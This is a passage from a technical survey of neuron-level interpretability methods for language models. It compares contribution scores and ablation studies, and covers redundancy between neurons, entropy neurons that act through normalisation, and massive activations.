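Arora and colleagues also tested the small groups of neurons they had found for the Dallas question. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, generally in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, led the model to name other state capitals. Scaling the "state" group had no effect on the top answer, although its neurons had also met the threshold for a high score.

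They then took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. So a neuron with a high score can matter by itself, though they chose this one because it stood out.

### Eight scores compared

Shilov and colleagues compared eight contribution scores to find out which component of a score accounts for its performance. For each score, they picked the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on each of a million prompts, and grouped neurons that they often picked together. They then tested the groups on about 850,000 other prompts.

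A group counts as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests in at least one layer. First, removing the group must change the model's prediction substantially. Second, removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers must also change the prediction substantially, since otherwise those layers would not matter for the prompt. Third, keeping the group while removing the rest must leave the prediction almost unchanged. A few neurons that score highly on very many prompts stay in place during the second and third tests.

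| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Activation relative to its usual range × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the lead over the second choice | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the outgoing vector | 2.74% |
| Activation | 2.72% |
| Activation relative to its usual range | 2.53% |
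| *Groups from the first score, with neurons shuffled* | 2.91% |

Multiplying the activation by the length of the outgoing vector raised the share of explained prompts by only 0.02 percentage points. Multiplying by the gradient more than tripled that share. For this task, measuring how much a neuron added to the residual stream helped little unless the score also included how sensitive the model's answer was to the addition.

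The shuffled groups are a demanding baseline because their neurons had already been selected by gradient. Shilov and colleagues made them by swapping neurons in the same layer between groups that the first score had found. Activation size did slightly worse than this baseline, but that does not mean it was worse than picking neurons at random.

They also checked the score against neurons that Feucht and colleagues (2026) had identified through interventions. Those interventions had linked 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 to addition, and the 40 neurons with the highest activation times gradient included 17 of them. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 identified neurons. The agreement is far too high for chance, but selecting the top 40 by score alone would have missed 11 of the addition neurons.

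The comparison uses the absolute values of the scores, so it doesn't test whether their signs are correct. Because the tests apply to groups of neurons, a neuron that contributes nothing can get credit for the others' success. The best score left about 90 percent of the prompts unexplained, although the network's predictions on some of those prompts may not depend on any small group of neurons.

### Learning the scores from interventions

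Scores can be trained on removals to predict what removing neurons does. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the procedure draws a random number *k* and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*, with larger weights for higher scores. It then replaces each component's output with a mixture of its normal value and its value on the other prompt, using more of the normal value when the weight is higher. It measures how strongly the model's output still favors the original answer, and adjusts all the scores by gradient descent to make the output favor that answer more.

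Since *k* varies, the scores have to produce good circuits of every size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like the nested dolls in the name. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are nearly those of a version of integrated gradients, an older method, shifted to average zero. Further training can then correct these scores using the results of interventions on many components at once.

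They tested the method on the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, with four tasks on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic. The first measure is faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The second, compactness, is the average share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, weighted toward small circuits. The table shows both measures averaged over the eight tasks.

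| Ranking of MLP neurons | Average faithfulness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Learned scores, default version | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Learned scores, trained more on small circuits | 3.90 | 0.62 |

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the intact model does, and a faithfulness of 6 means that it does so six times as strongly. The learned scores' much higher values in the first column therefore don't show that their circuits match the model better. Faithfulness can rise this far when the circuit leaves out neurons that favour the wrong answer. The learned scores are very good at finding neurons whose removal strengthens the right answer, which is what their training rewards, but the resulting circuit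 is a poor description of how the full model balances the two answers.

Integrated gradients did better on compactness than the default version and almost as well as the version trained for small circuits. So a formula that never removes a neuron can come close to a method trained on interventions, at least when the task is to find a small circuit that still gives the right answer.

### Why single effects can mislead, and what attribution patching misses

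In the same study, Arora, Acharya and colleagues also compared rankings of larger units: attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For one ranking, they replaced each component's output separately with its value on the other prompt and ranked the components by the measured effect. This ranking used actual removal effects, not approximations, yet circuits built from it had an average faithfulness score of 1.15 over twelve tasks, while those built from integrated gradients with ten steps scored 1.30.

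So even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing each component alone would not have given the best circuits. A circuit test removes many components at once, so interactions between them matter. Integrated gradients measures slopes as the whole input moves from one prompt to the other, and it may have done better here because this includes states where many components have changed together.

This affects how much repairing attribution patching can help, since the method estimates the effect of each component on its own. Kramár and colleagues corrected it for saturated attention and for cancellation. The resulting method, AtP*, was better at finding components with large individual effects. They also showed how to put an upper bound on the probability that any such components remain undetected.

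In the circuit tests, however, the corrections made no visible difference. Attribution patching and AtP* each averaged 0.87 on the eight combinations of task and model with results for both methods. Ten-step integrated gradients scored 1.31 on the same eight. These results again concern heads and whole blocks, so they don't show whether the corrections would help more with single neurons.

Small changes to a method can matter as much as which method is used. Integrated gradients scored only 0.82 over the twelve tasks with five steps instead of ten, while going from ten steps to thirty changed nothing. Conductance, also with five steps, scored 0.83, so its mathematical difference from the common variant had little effect.

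RelP scored 0.72 on these larger units, worse than integrated gradients, although it had been the better method for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement. Its frozen attention weights may be part of the reason, since AttnLRP, a related method that doesn't freeze them, scored 1.32. No method was best for every kind of unit and every measure.

### Order, sign and ratio

There is good evidence that neurons at the top of a contribution ranking matter more when removed than those at the bottom, but much weaker evidence that the scores correctly order neurons close together in the ranking. For example, if four neurons have removal effects of 8, 6, 1 and 0.5 and contribution scores of 5, 7, 0.2 and 0.9, the scores put the right two neurons in the top half but get the order within each half wrong. Removing either half would still give the same result as with a perfect ranking. Nearly all the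 tests on language models remove or keep large groups of neurons, so they would not detect these errors.

The best evidence that a score's sign predicts the direction of removal's effect is the refusal experiment, in which removing rows scored as favouring compliance made the models refuse more. But the experiment removed thousands of rows together, so some of them could have had the wrong sign without changing the outcome.

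Of these experiments, only the comparison on handwritten digits tests whether the ratios match, and the audit of weight rows gives a reason to doubt that they do. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, removing the 15 percent of rows with the lowest combined rank raised perplexity from 13.3 to 323. Removing another 10 percent lowered it to 75. If removing each row did a fixed amount of harm in proportion to its importance score, removing more rows could not have lowered perplexity.

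## Do the effects of single neurons add up?

As the results for LLaMA-3.2-3B suggest, the harm from a removal can depend on what else is missing. Researchers nevertheless often measure the effect of removing neurons one at a time and then draw conclusions about groups. For example, they might delete the thousand neurons with the smallest effects and expect little harm. This works if the effects add up, meaning that removing several neurons together changes the output by the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. The difference between the two is the interaction:

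interaction = joint effect − sum of single effects

In the capped example, where removing both neurons lowers the output by 5, the interaction is 5 − 3 − 0 = 2. For larger groups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* splits the joint effect into one term for each subgroup, much as the proof for the Shapley value does. Removing neurons one at a time measures only the terms for single neurons.

### Redundancy, thresholds and cancellation

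When neurons are redundant, the sum of their single effects understates their joint effect. For example, if two neurons each add 5 to an output capped at 5, removing either one alone changes nothing, so their single effects sum to 0. Removing both lowers the output by 5.

Because of thresholds, adding up the effects of removing single neurons can underestimate or overestimate the effect of removing them together. Suppose a later neuron adds 6 to the output, but only if it receives at least 4. If three earlier neurons send it 2 each, removing any one of them has no effect, but removing two lowers the output by 6, while the single effects add up to 0 + 0 = 0. If only two neurons send it 2 each, removing either one lowers the output by 6. The single effects then add up to 6 + 6 = 12, but removing both neurons still lowers the output by only 6.

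The signed effects of neurons can cancel and still add up. If one neuron raises the output by 10 and another lowers it by 9, removing both lowers the output by 10 − 9 = 1, which matches the sum of their signed effects. Adding the effects gives the wrong answer only if their signs are ignored, which would give a change of 10 + 9 = 19.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. An OR gate works if any one of its inputs is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The paper proves that removing parts from an intact network can't find every input of an OR gate, while restoring parts to an ablated network can't find every input of an AND gate. Most methods for finding circuits start from the intact network, so they tend to miss redundant components.

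### Six neurons and the word "an"

Shilov and colleagues measured redundancy in the six neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel when the previous word is "an". They tested all 64 combinations of these neurons on 100 prompts, after removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. For each combination, they measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In the table, A, B and C are neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12.

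| Neurons left in place | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| A and B | 0.07 |
| B and C | about 0.2 |
| All except A and B | 0.65 |
| A | 0.68 |
| All except A, B and C | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons raises the divergence by at most about 0.01, so their individual effects add up to no more than about 0.06, but removing all six together raises it by 4.5.

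Neuron A can produce most of the group's effect alone. When the whole group has been removed, restoring just A cuts the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing only A from the full group makes almost no difference, and B and C together can replace it. Ranking the neurons by single removals would therefore put A level with the other five.

These neurons might still have additive effects on the logits, because the softmax can produce this pattern. Suppose that words beginning with a consonant start 4 logits ahead of words beginning with a vowel, and that each of six neurons raises the logits of the vowel words by 2. With all six neurons, the vowel words lead by 8 and, if we treat the choice as binary, have 99.97 percent of the probability. Removing one neuron reduces this to 99.75 percent, and removing all six reduces it to about 2 percent. Each neuron has the same effect on the logits however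 many others are present, but almost no effect on the probabilities until several are gone. Shilov and colleagues measured changes in probabilities, so their test doesn't distinguish this explanation from one in which later components react to the removal.

Removing the six neurons from the otherwise intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99 on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Removing all but four of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers did less damage, with a median of 3.15. Some of the other neurons probably push the prediction towards the wrong words once the six are gone.

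Another group in the same model is less redundant. Its seven neurons help the model copy a word from earlier in the text. Removing one of them raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so a single removal was enough to find the important neuron.

### Additive in parts but not as a whole

Effects can also add up within each of two groups but not when the groups are combined. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed attention heads from GPT-2 small in the task where the model must name the person who receives a gift. The intact model favours the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and the table shows how much each removal reduced this lead.

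| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

When the main heads or the backup heads are tested separately, their effects roughly add up. Removing all eleven heads together has almost twice the effect of the sum of their individual effects, because each group can stand in for the other. The final softmax can't cause this discrepancy, since the effect is measured as a difference between logits. For random sets of eleven heads, the effects were approximately additive.

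Other recent studies of large components also found mixed results. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed ten heads linked to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the individual effects for one kind of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for others. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a whole community of heads does far more damage than expected from removing its parts separately. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) paired one head with one MLP block in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found a sizeable interaction in all three cases it tested.

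### Effects too small to measure

Adding up the effects of single neurons requires measuring each effect, which may be impossible for a typical neuron. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 MLP neurons that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mishra removed neurons in groups of different sizes and measured how much the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) changed on written reasoning about school mathematics problems.

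To estimate the smallest change this setup could detect, Mishra disturbed the model by about as much as a rounding error, without removing anything. The estimate was 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The median effect of removing one neuron was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of that.

Rankings of single neurons were also unrepeatable. Mishra computed the effects separately on two halves of the data and compared the resulting rankings.

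| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

For single neurons, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. The negative correlation for groups of three is hard to explain except as noise, which suggests that the correlations are imprecise. For groups of 100, the rankings agreed well, and for larger groups the correlation stayed above 0.8.

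Mishra then compared the joint effect of removing 100 neurons with the signed sum of their single effects, for 50 such groups. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. But the sum of the single effects was negative in all 50, which would suggest that removing the neurons improves the model. The joint effect and the sum therefore had opposite signs in those 45 groups, and the joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel.

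The summed effects of single neurons were always negative and about ten times as large as the joint effects, so the negative effects far outweighed the positive ones. Cancellation between positive and negative effects therefore doesn't explain these results, since it would have brought the sums close to zero.

A shared measurement error could produce the same pattern. Each single effect is the loss without the neuron minus the loss of the intact model. If rounding happened to make the intact model's loss slightly too high, every single effect would come out too low by the same amount. Adding up 100 single effects would count this error 100 times, but removing the whole group would count it only once. Suppose that removing any one neuron really raises the loss by 0.3 and that the error is −2.7, both in units of 10⁻⁵:

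- Measured effect of one neuron: 0.3 − 2.7 = −2.4
- Sum of 100 measured effects: −240
- Measured effect of removing the group: 100 × 0.3 − 2.7 = 27.3

These invented numbers match the size of the median single effect, the opposite signs and the ratio of about one to ten, even though the true effects add up perfectly. An error of this size would be well below the measurement floor, and it is also plausible because Mishra ran the model in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

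Real interactions between neurons could also explain the results. A group of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, so the single effects could truly sum to −240 if each pair added an interaction of 0.054. Repeating the measurements in a more precise number format would help to decide between the two explanations, as would comparing each removal with a harmless disturbance instead of with the intact model.

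The study's scoring method also raises doubt. Mishra names attribution patching as the estimator for neurons, but its ranking correlated at only 0.65 with true ablation and failed the study's own validation test. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a typical neuron's effect was not measurable in this setup than that the effects cancel.

The median is also a poor guide to the most important neurons. Removing the top 1 percent of neurons by score, about 2,500 of them, raised the loss by 0.70, an average of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per neuron and almost three times the measurement floor. Removing random groups raised it by between 0.007 and 0.085. So scores for individual neurons can still identify a group that matters, even if the order within it is unreliable. Removing the top 10 percent, ten times as many neurons, raised the loss by 1.68, which is only 2.4 times as much.

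### Components that look dispensable one at a time

The effects of large components are easier to measure, but redundancy can still make the effect of a single component misleading. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Each network had 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 whole MLP blocks). Ye ranked them by the size of their gradients and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when each component's output was replaced with the average.

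The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. Across the ten sorting networks, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

These results are about gradient size, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so they don't show that contribution scores fail. Ye's gradient is the slope of the network's error with respect to a component's weights, rather than with respect to its activation. Suppose a component multiplies an activation of 5 by a weight of 0.01. It contributes only 0.05, but the slope of its output with respect to the weight is 5. Ye acknowledges this difference and tests gradient size because engineers often use it to decide what to remove.

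Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks much higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting networks, removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a network's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. The joint drop is 14 times the average drop for one component. Ye reports this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but if the effects were additive, the predicted drop would be the sum of the individual drops.

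The correct factor depends on how many components the joint test removed. If it removed two, as Ye did when comparing classes of component, the single effects predict 6.2 points and the factor is about 7. The ten sorting networks had 35 heads classed as bloats, an average of 3.5 per network. If the test removed all the bloats in each network, the prediction is about 11 points and the factor is about 4. Both factors still suggest redundancy, but much less than a factor of 14 does.

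Redundancy also varied greatly between networks. In one, removing either of two bloats lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing both lowered it by 14, less than the 18 expected if the effects added up. In another, removing one bloat at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing them together cut it from 73 percent to zero.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components, but the joint removals give some support to the gradient ranking. Removing the top two bloats from a sorting network lowered performance by 25.4 points on average. Removing the top two "hidden heroes", which rank low by gradient and high by ablation, lowered it by 13.9. The effects varied widely in both cases, but the averages suggest that single ablation had undervalued the bloats.

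### When three units are enough

In some large models, removing a handful of units together destroys the ability to produce language. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for such sets in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Starting with the highest-ranked, they then zeroed one more unit at a time until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took only three units in six of the models and 45 in the most resistant one.

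One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was asked for the capital of France. With one unit masked, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738. With two masked, the probability was 0.457, and "Paris" was still the top answer. With three masked, the probability fell to 0.000005, and "Paris" ranked 30,698th.

Qin and colleagues call these units neurons but don't define the term precisely. They mask individual entries at the matrices inside attention and MLP blocks. Most of the critical units are at the "down projection", the matrix that maps an MLP block's hidden activations back to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, but that model has only about 2.4 million hidden MLP neurons, 29,568 in each of its 80 layers. So a critical unit may be one entry of an MLP block's output, to which every neuron in the block contributes.

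Masking units at the two matrices that compute the hidden activations did much less damage than masking them at the down projection. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking the 1,000 highest-ranked units at those two matrices raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307, while masking four units at the down projection raised it above a million. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found a similar collapse in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text, after masking four units at the down projection. Masking four random units had a negligible effect.

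Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical units in two small Llama models. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of masked units.

| Units masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

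The jump is large in the loss too, although perplexity exaggerates it because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. In the 1B model, the effects of masking each of the four units alone add up to a 0.09 increase in loss, while masking all four together raises it by 11.4, about 125 times as much. Masking the unit with the smallest individual effect raises the loss by 0.011 when the other three are intact and by 11.1 when they are already masked.

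These models keep working as long as any one of the four units is left, which fits redundancy better than mutual dependence. Qin and colleagues suggest that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which each one depends on the others, but such a circuit would fail as soon as any unit was missing.

The same paper also measured the effect of weakening the units instead of removing them. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has seven critical units, Qin and colleagues multiplied all seven activations by the same factor.

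| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |

Halving the activations does little harm, but reducing them to 30 percent of their normal values makes the model collapse. Small changes from the normal values hardly affect perplexity, so a score based on the gradient there would do little to predict the collapse. When Qin and colleagues ranked units by gradient size instead, masking up to 1,000 of them caused only a limited rise in perplexity in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Ranking by activation size also missed the small sets of units that cause collapse.

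Removing random groups is unlikely to reveal such sets either. When Shah and colleagues ablate a random 5 percent of components at a time, they remove any particular four together in only about one trial in 160,000. At 10 percent, the rate is one in 10,000.

Reversing the sign of the seven activations in Llama-3.3-70B, while keeping their size, raised perplexity only to 25.8, far less than setting them to zero did. The model therefore seems to depend more on the size of these activations than on their sign.

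## Neurons that act through normalisation and later layers

Normalisation may help to explain why Llama-3.3-70B still worked when its seven critical units changed sign but not when they were removed. RMSNorm squares every entry of the residual stream before averaging, so an entry of −50 raises the divisor as much as an entry of 50, and an entry of 0 doesn't raise it at all. A neuron can therefore change the output without favouring any token over another.

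Direct logit attribution holds the normalisation divisor fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing that divisor. It also misses effects through later heads and neurons. Some neurons therefore have a direct attribution near zero but a large effect when removed.

### Measuring direct and total effects

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how much of a neuron's effect goes through the divisor. They studied neurons in the last layer of several language models, where no later head or neuron can react to a removal. They replaced a neuron's activation *a* with its average *ā*, which changes the final residual stream from **x** to

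**x**′ = **x** + (*ā* − *a*) × **d**

where **d** is the neuron's outgoing vector. Let *L*(**x**, *s*) be the loss when the model divides the stream **x** by *s* before computing the logits. The intact run has the divisor *s*, and *s*′ is the new divisor computed from **x**′. Averaged over many tokens,

total effect = average of |*L*(**x**′, *s*′) − *L*(**x**, *s*)|

direct effect = average of |*L*(**x**′, *s*) − *L*(**x**, *s*)|

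The two formulas differ only in the divisor used after the replacement. Stolfo and colleagues calculate the share of a neuron's effect that goes through normalisation as 1 − direct effect / total effect. If a neuron's total effect is 0.05 and its direct effect is 0.01, that share is 80 percent.

### A neuron that adds nothing to any logit

Suppose the residual stream has four entries and the two candidate outputs are "Paris" and "Lyon". The logit of "Paris" is 3 times the first entry after normalisation, and the logit of "Lyon" is 3 times the third. A neuron with an activation of 4 and an outgoing vector of (0, 0, 0, 2) adds 8 to the fourth entry. Neither logit depends directly on that entry, so the neuron's direct contribution to both is zero.

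| | Neuron active | Neuron set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (4, 4, 2, 8) | (4, 4, 2, 0) |
| Divisor (root mean square) | 5 | 3 |
| Logit of "Paris" | 2.4 | 4 |
| Logit of "Lyon" | 1.2 | 2 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 77% | 88% |

Removing the neuron reduces the divisor from 5 to 3, which multiplies both logits by 5/3 and makes the model more confident. "Paris" stays ahead because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order, so the neuron has no importance if importance is measured by whether removing it changes the answer.

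The neuron's effect on the loss depends on which answer is right. Removing it lowers the loss by 0.14 if the answer is "Paris" and raises the loss by 0.66 if the answer is "Lyon". When "Paris" is right about 83 percent of the time, these changes average to zero. Stolfo and colleagues average absolute changes instead, so their measure can't show whether a neuron helps the model on balance.

Some contribution scores do detect such a neuron. The lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" is 1.2 logits with the neuron and 2 without it, so the neuron lowers the lead by 0.8. Activation times gradient gives −0.77, close to the true figure, because the gradient accounts for the change in the divisor. RelP freezes the divisor and gives zero, as direct logit attribution does.

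### Entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons like this in real models. They call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's output, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 had long outgoing vectors but hardly affected the logits. GPT-2's training penalised large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that these vectors would have shrunk unless they were useful.

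The unembedding matrix holds a vector for each token and turns the final residual stream into logits. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257. Any such matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies a vector in that direction. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply at about the 755th, so the last dozen directions have little direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons' outgoing vectors lie almost entirely in those directions.

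When an entropy neuron is very active, it adds a long vector to the residual stream in a direction that barely affects the logits directly. The stream gets longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number. This shrinks the parts that determine the logits, which brings the logits closer together and flattens the softmax probabilities.

Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Keeping the divisor fixed therefore makes little difference to the measured effect of a typical neuron in the last layer, but it leaves out most of the effect of the entropy neurons.

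Normalisation accounts for about 80 percent of the strongest entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may be one reason for the difference. The unembedding matrix had smaller singular values in a version of Pythia trained with dropout than in an otherwise identical version trained without it, and the gap was largest in the directions that the matrix maps close to zero.

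As in the example with "Paris" and "Lyon", removing entropy neurons rarely changes the model's top prediction. In LLaMA2 7B, removing some of them changed entropy a lot but almost never changed the predicted token. These neurons would look unimportant in a test of accuracy but could rank near the top in a test of how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small shows why a model might benefit from less confidence. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is strongest when a text repeats itself and the model can predict the next token by copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row, and during the repetition held the neuron's activation down to its average over the first occurrence. The entropy of the predictions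 fell by up to 70 percent, and by up to 20 percent in natural text with repeated phrases.

Part of the neuron's activation comes from induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of a phrase and copy what followed. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell substantially. The head therefore affects the model's confidence by activating a neuron that raises the divisor, and direct logit attribution does not measure this effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), a study of conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, follows up by examining whether entropy neurons help to regulate copying.

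Neurons can also change confidence through the logits themselves. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons, but only with a suitable choice of tokens. If a researcher compares the logits of two equally common words, such a neuron appears to have no effect.

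Further training does not seem to replace entropy neurons. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which often makes them overconfident. The entropy neurons were largely the same, and Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't account for the difference in confidence.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

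If entropy neurons work through the divisor, they should stop mattering in a model where the divisor can't vary. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor with a constant equal to its average value, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. On a filtered set of texts, the finished models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparable models with normalisation.

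In GPT-2 Medium, they then replaced the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, with their averages. This changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. In a control model given the same amount of further training but with normalisation kept, the effect was much smaller than in the original. Further training therefore weakened the effect, but it disappeared completely only when the divisor was constant.

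The model without normalisation was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. One would expect this if it had lost neurons that reduce confidence, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed. The rest of the network could have adjusted during the further training, so the small rise in loss doesn't show that entropy neurons were unimportant in the original model.

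Baroni and colleagues also tested the accuracy of direct logit attribution, using GPT-2 Small's attention heads rather than its neurons. For each head, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the divisor and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They call this change the direct effect, although it includes the change in the divisor, which Stolfo and colleagues leave out of theirs. The error in direct logit attribution averaged 49 percent of the direct effect's average size, and was zero without normalisation.

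With a constant divisor, the zero follows from the algebra. The 49 percent is more informative, but it seems to conflict with the finding that fixing the divisor hardly matters for random neurons. The results probably differ partly because a head usually adds much more to the stream than a neuron does, so removing it changes the divisor more. The two studies also measured different outputs. If every logit is near −100, reducing the divisor by 1 percent lowers each logit by about 1, which is a large error in a single logit but hardly changes the probabilities or the loss.

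Researchers had also blamed normalisation for some of attribution patching's errors. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with the results of real patching on 480 prompts about who receives a gift, patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate, so the errors in this test probably come from other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax or the MLP activation function.

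Removing normalisation also changed the residual stream vector at the first position in the text. In ordinary versions of GPT-2 Medium, the length of this vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the version without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500.

### Massive activations

A few very large entries can cause this kind of growth. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four of them in LLaMA2-7B. These are entries of the residual stream, not activations of MLP neurons. They are always entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector, and they occur only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, while a typical entry has a size of about 0.2.

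Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced these entries with fixed values in the layer where they first appear. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five standard tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
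| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

These are among the most important numbers in the model when measured by zero ablation, but they have no importance when measured by mean ablation. This is because they are nearly constant, like the neuron in the 1988 argument whose activation is always about 4. Optimal ablation would also give them no importance, since the best constant can't do more damage than the mean does.

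*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, the middle layers leave them almost unchanged, and one or more blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. At the first token, the large early addition is therefore mostly gone before the model computes logits.

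Direct contributions can't explain these neurons' effect on later predictions either. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, so what a neuron adds at the first token makes no direct contribution to the prediction at the last token, however large its total effect. Any effect on that prediction has to pass through attention heads.

LLaMA2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 entries. If two of them are 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest are small, the root mean square is about 46. Normalisation divides every entry by this, turning the two large entries into 55 and −32 (before any learned multipliers) and a typical entry of 0.2 into 0.004. The normalised vector is therefore almost the same whatever the first word was. Many attention heads use it as a default, directing most of their attention to the first token when no other token is more relevant. Researchers call this an attention sink.

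Removal is so destructive because it also changes the divisor. If the other entries have a root mean square of 1, setting the two large entries to zero reduces the divisor from 46 to about 1. Every other entry then becomes about 46 times larger after normalisation, and later layers receive a vector quite unlike those they received in training.

Language models can predict text well without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. The standard model's largest activation was 3,818, and its perplexity was 10.1. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Two other designs reduced it to 92 and 153, both with a perplexity of 10.0. The damage from zeroing massive activations in a trained model therefore shows only how much that particular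 model relies on them.

### From massive activations to neurons

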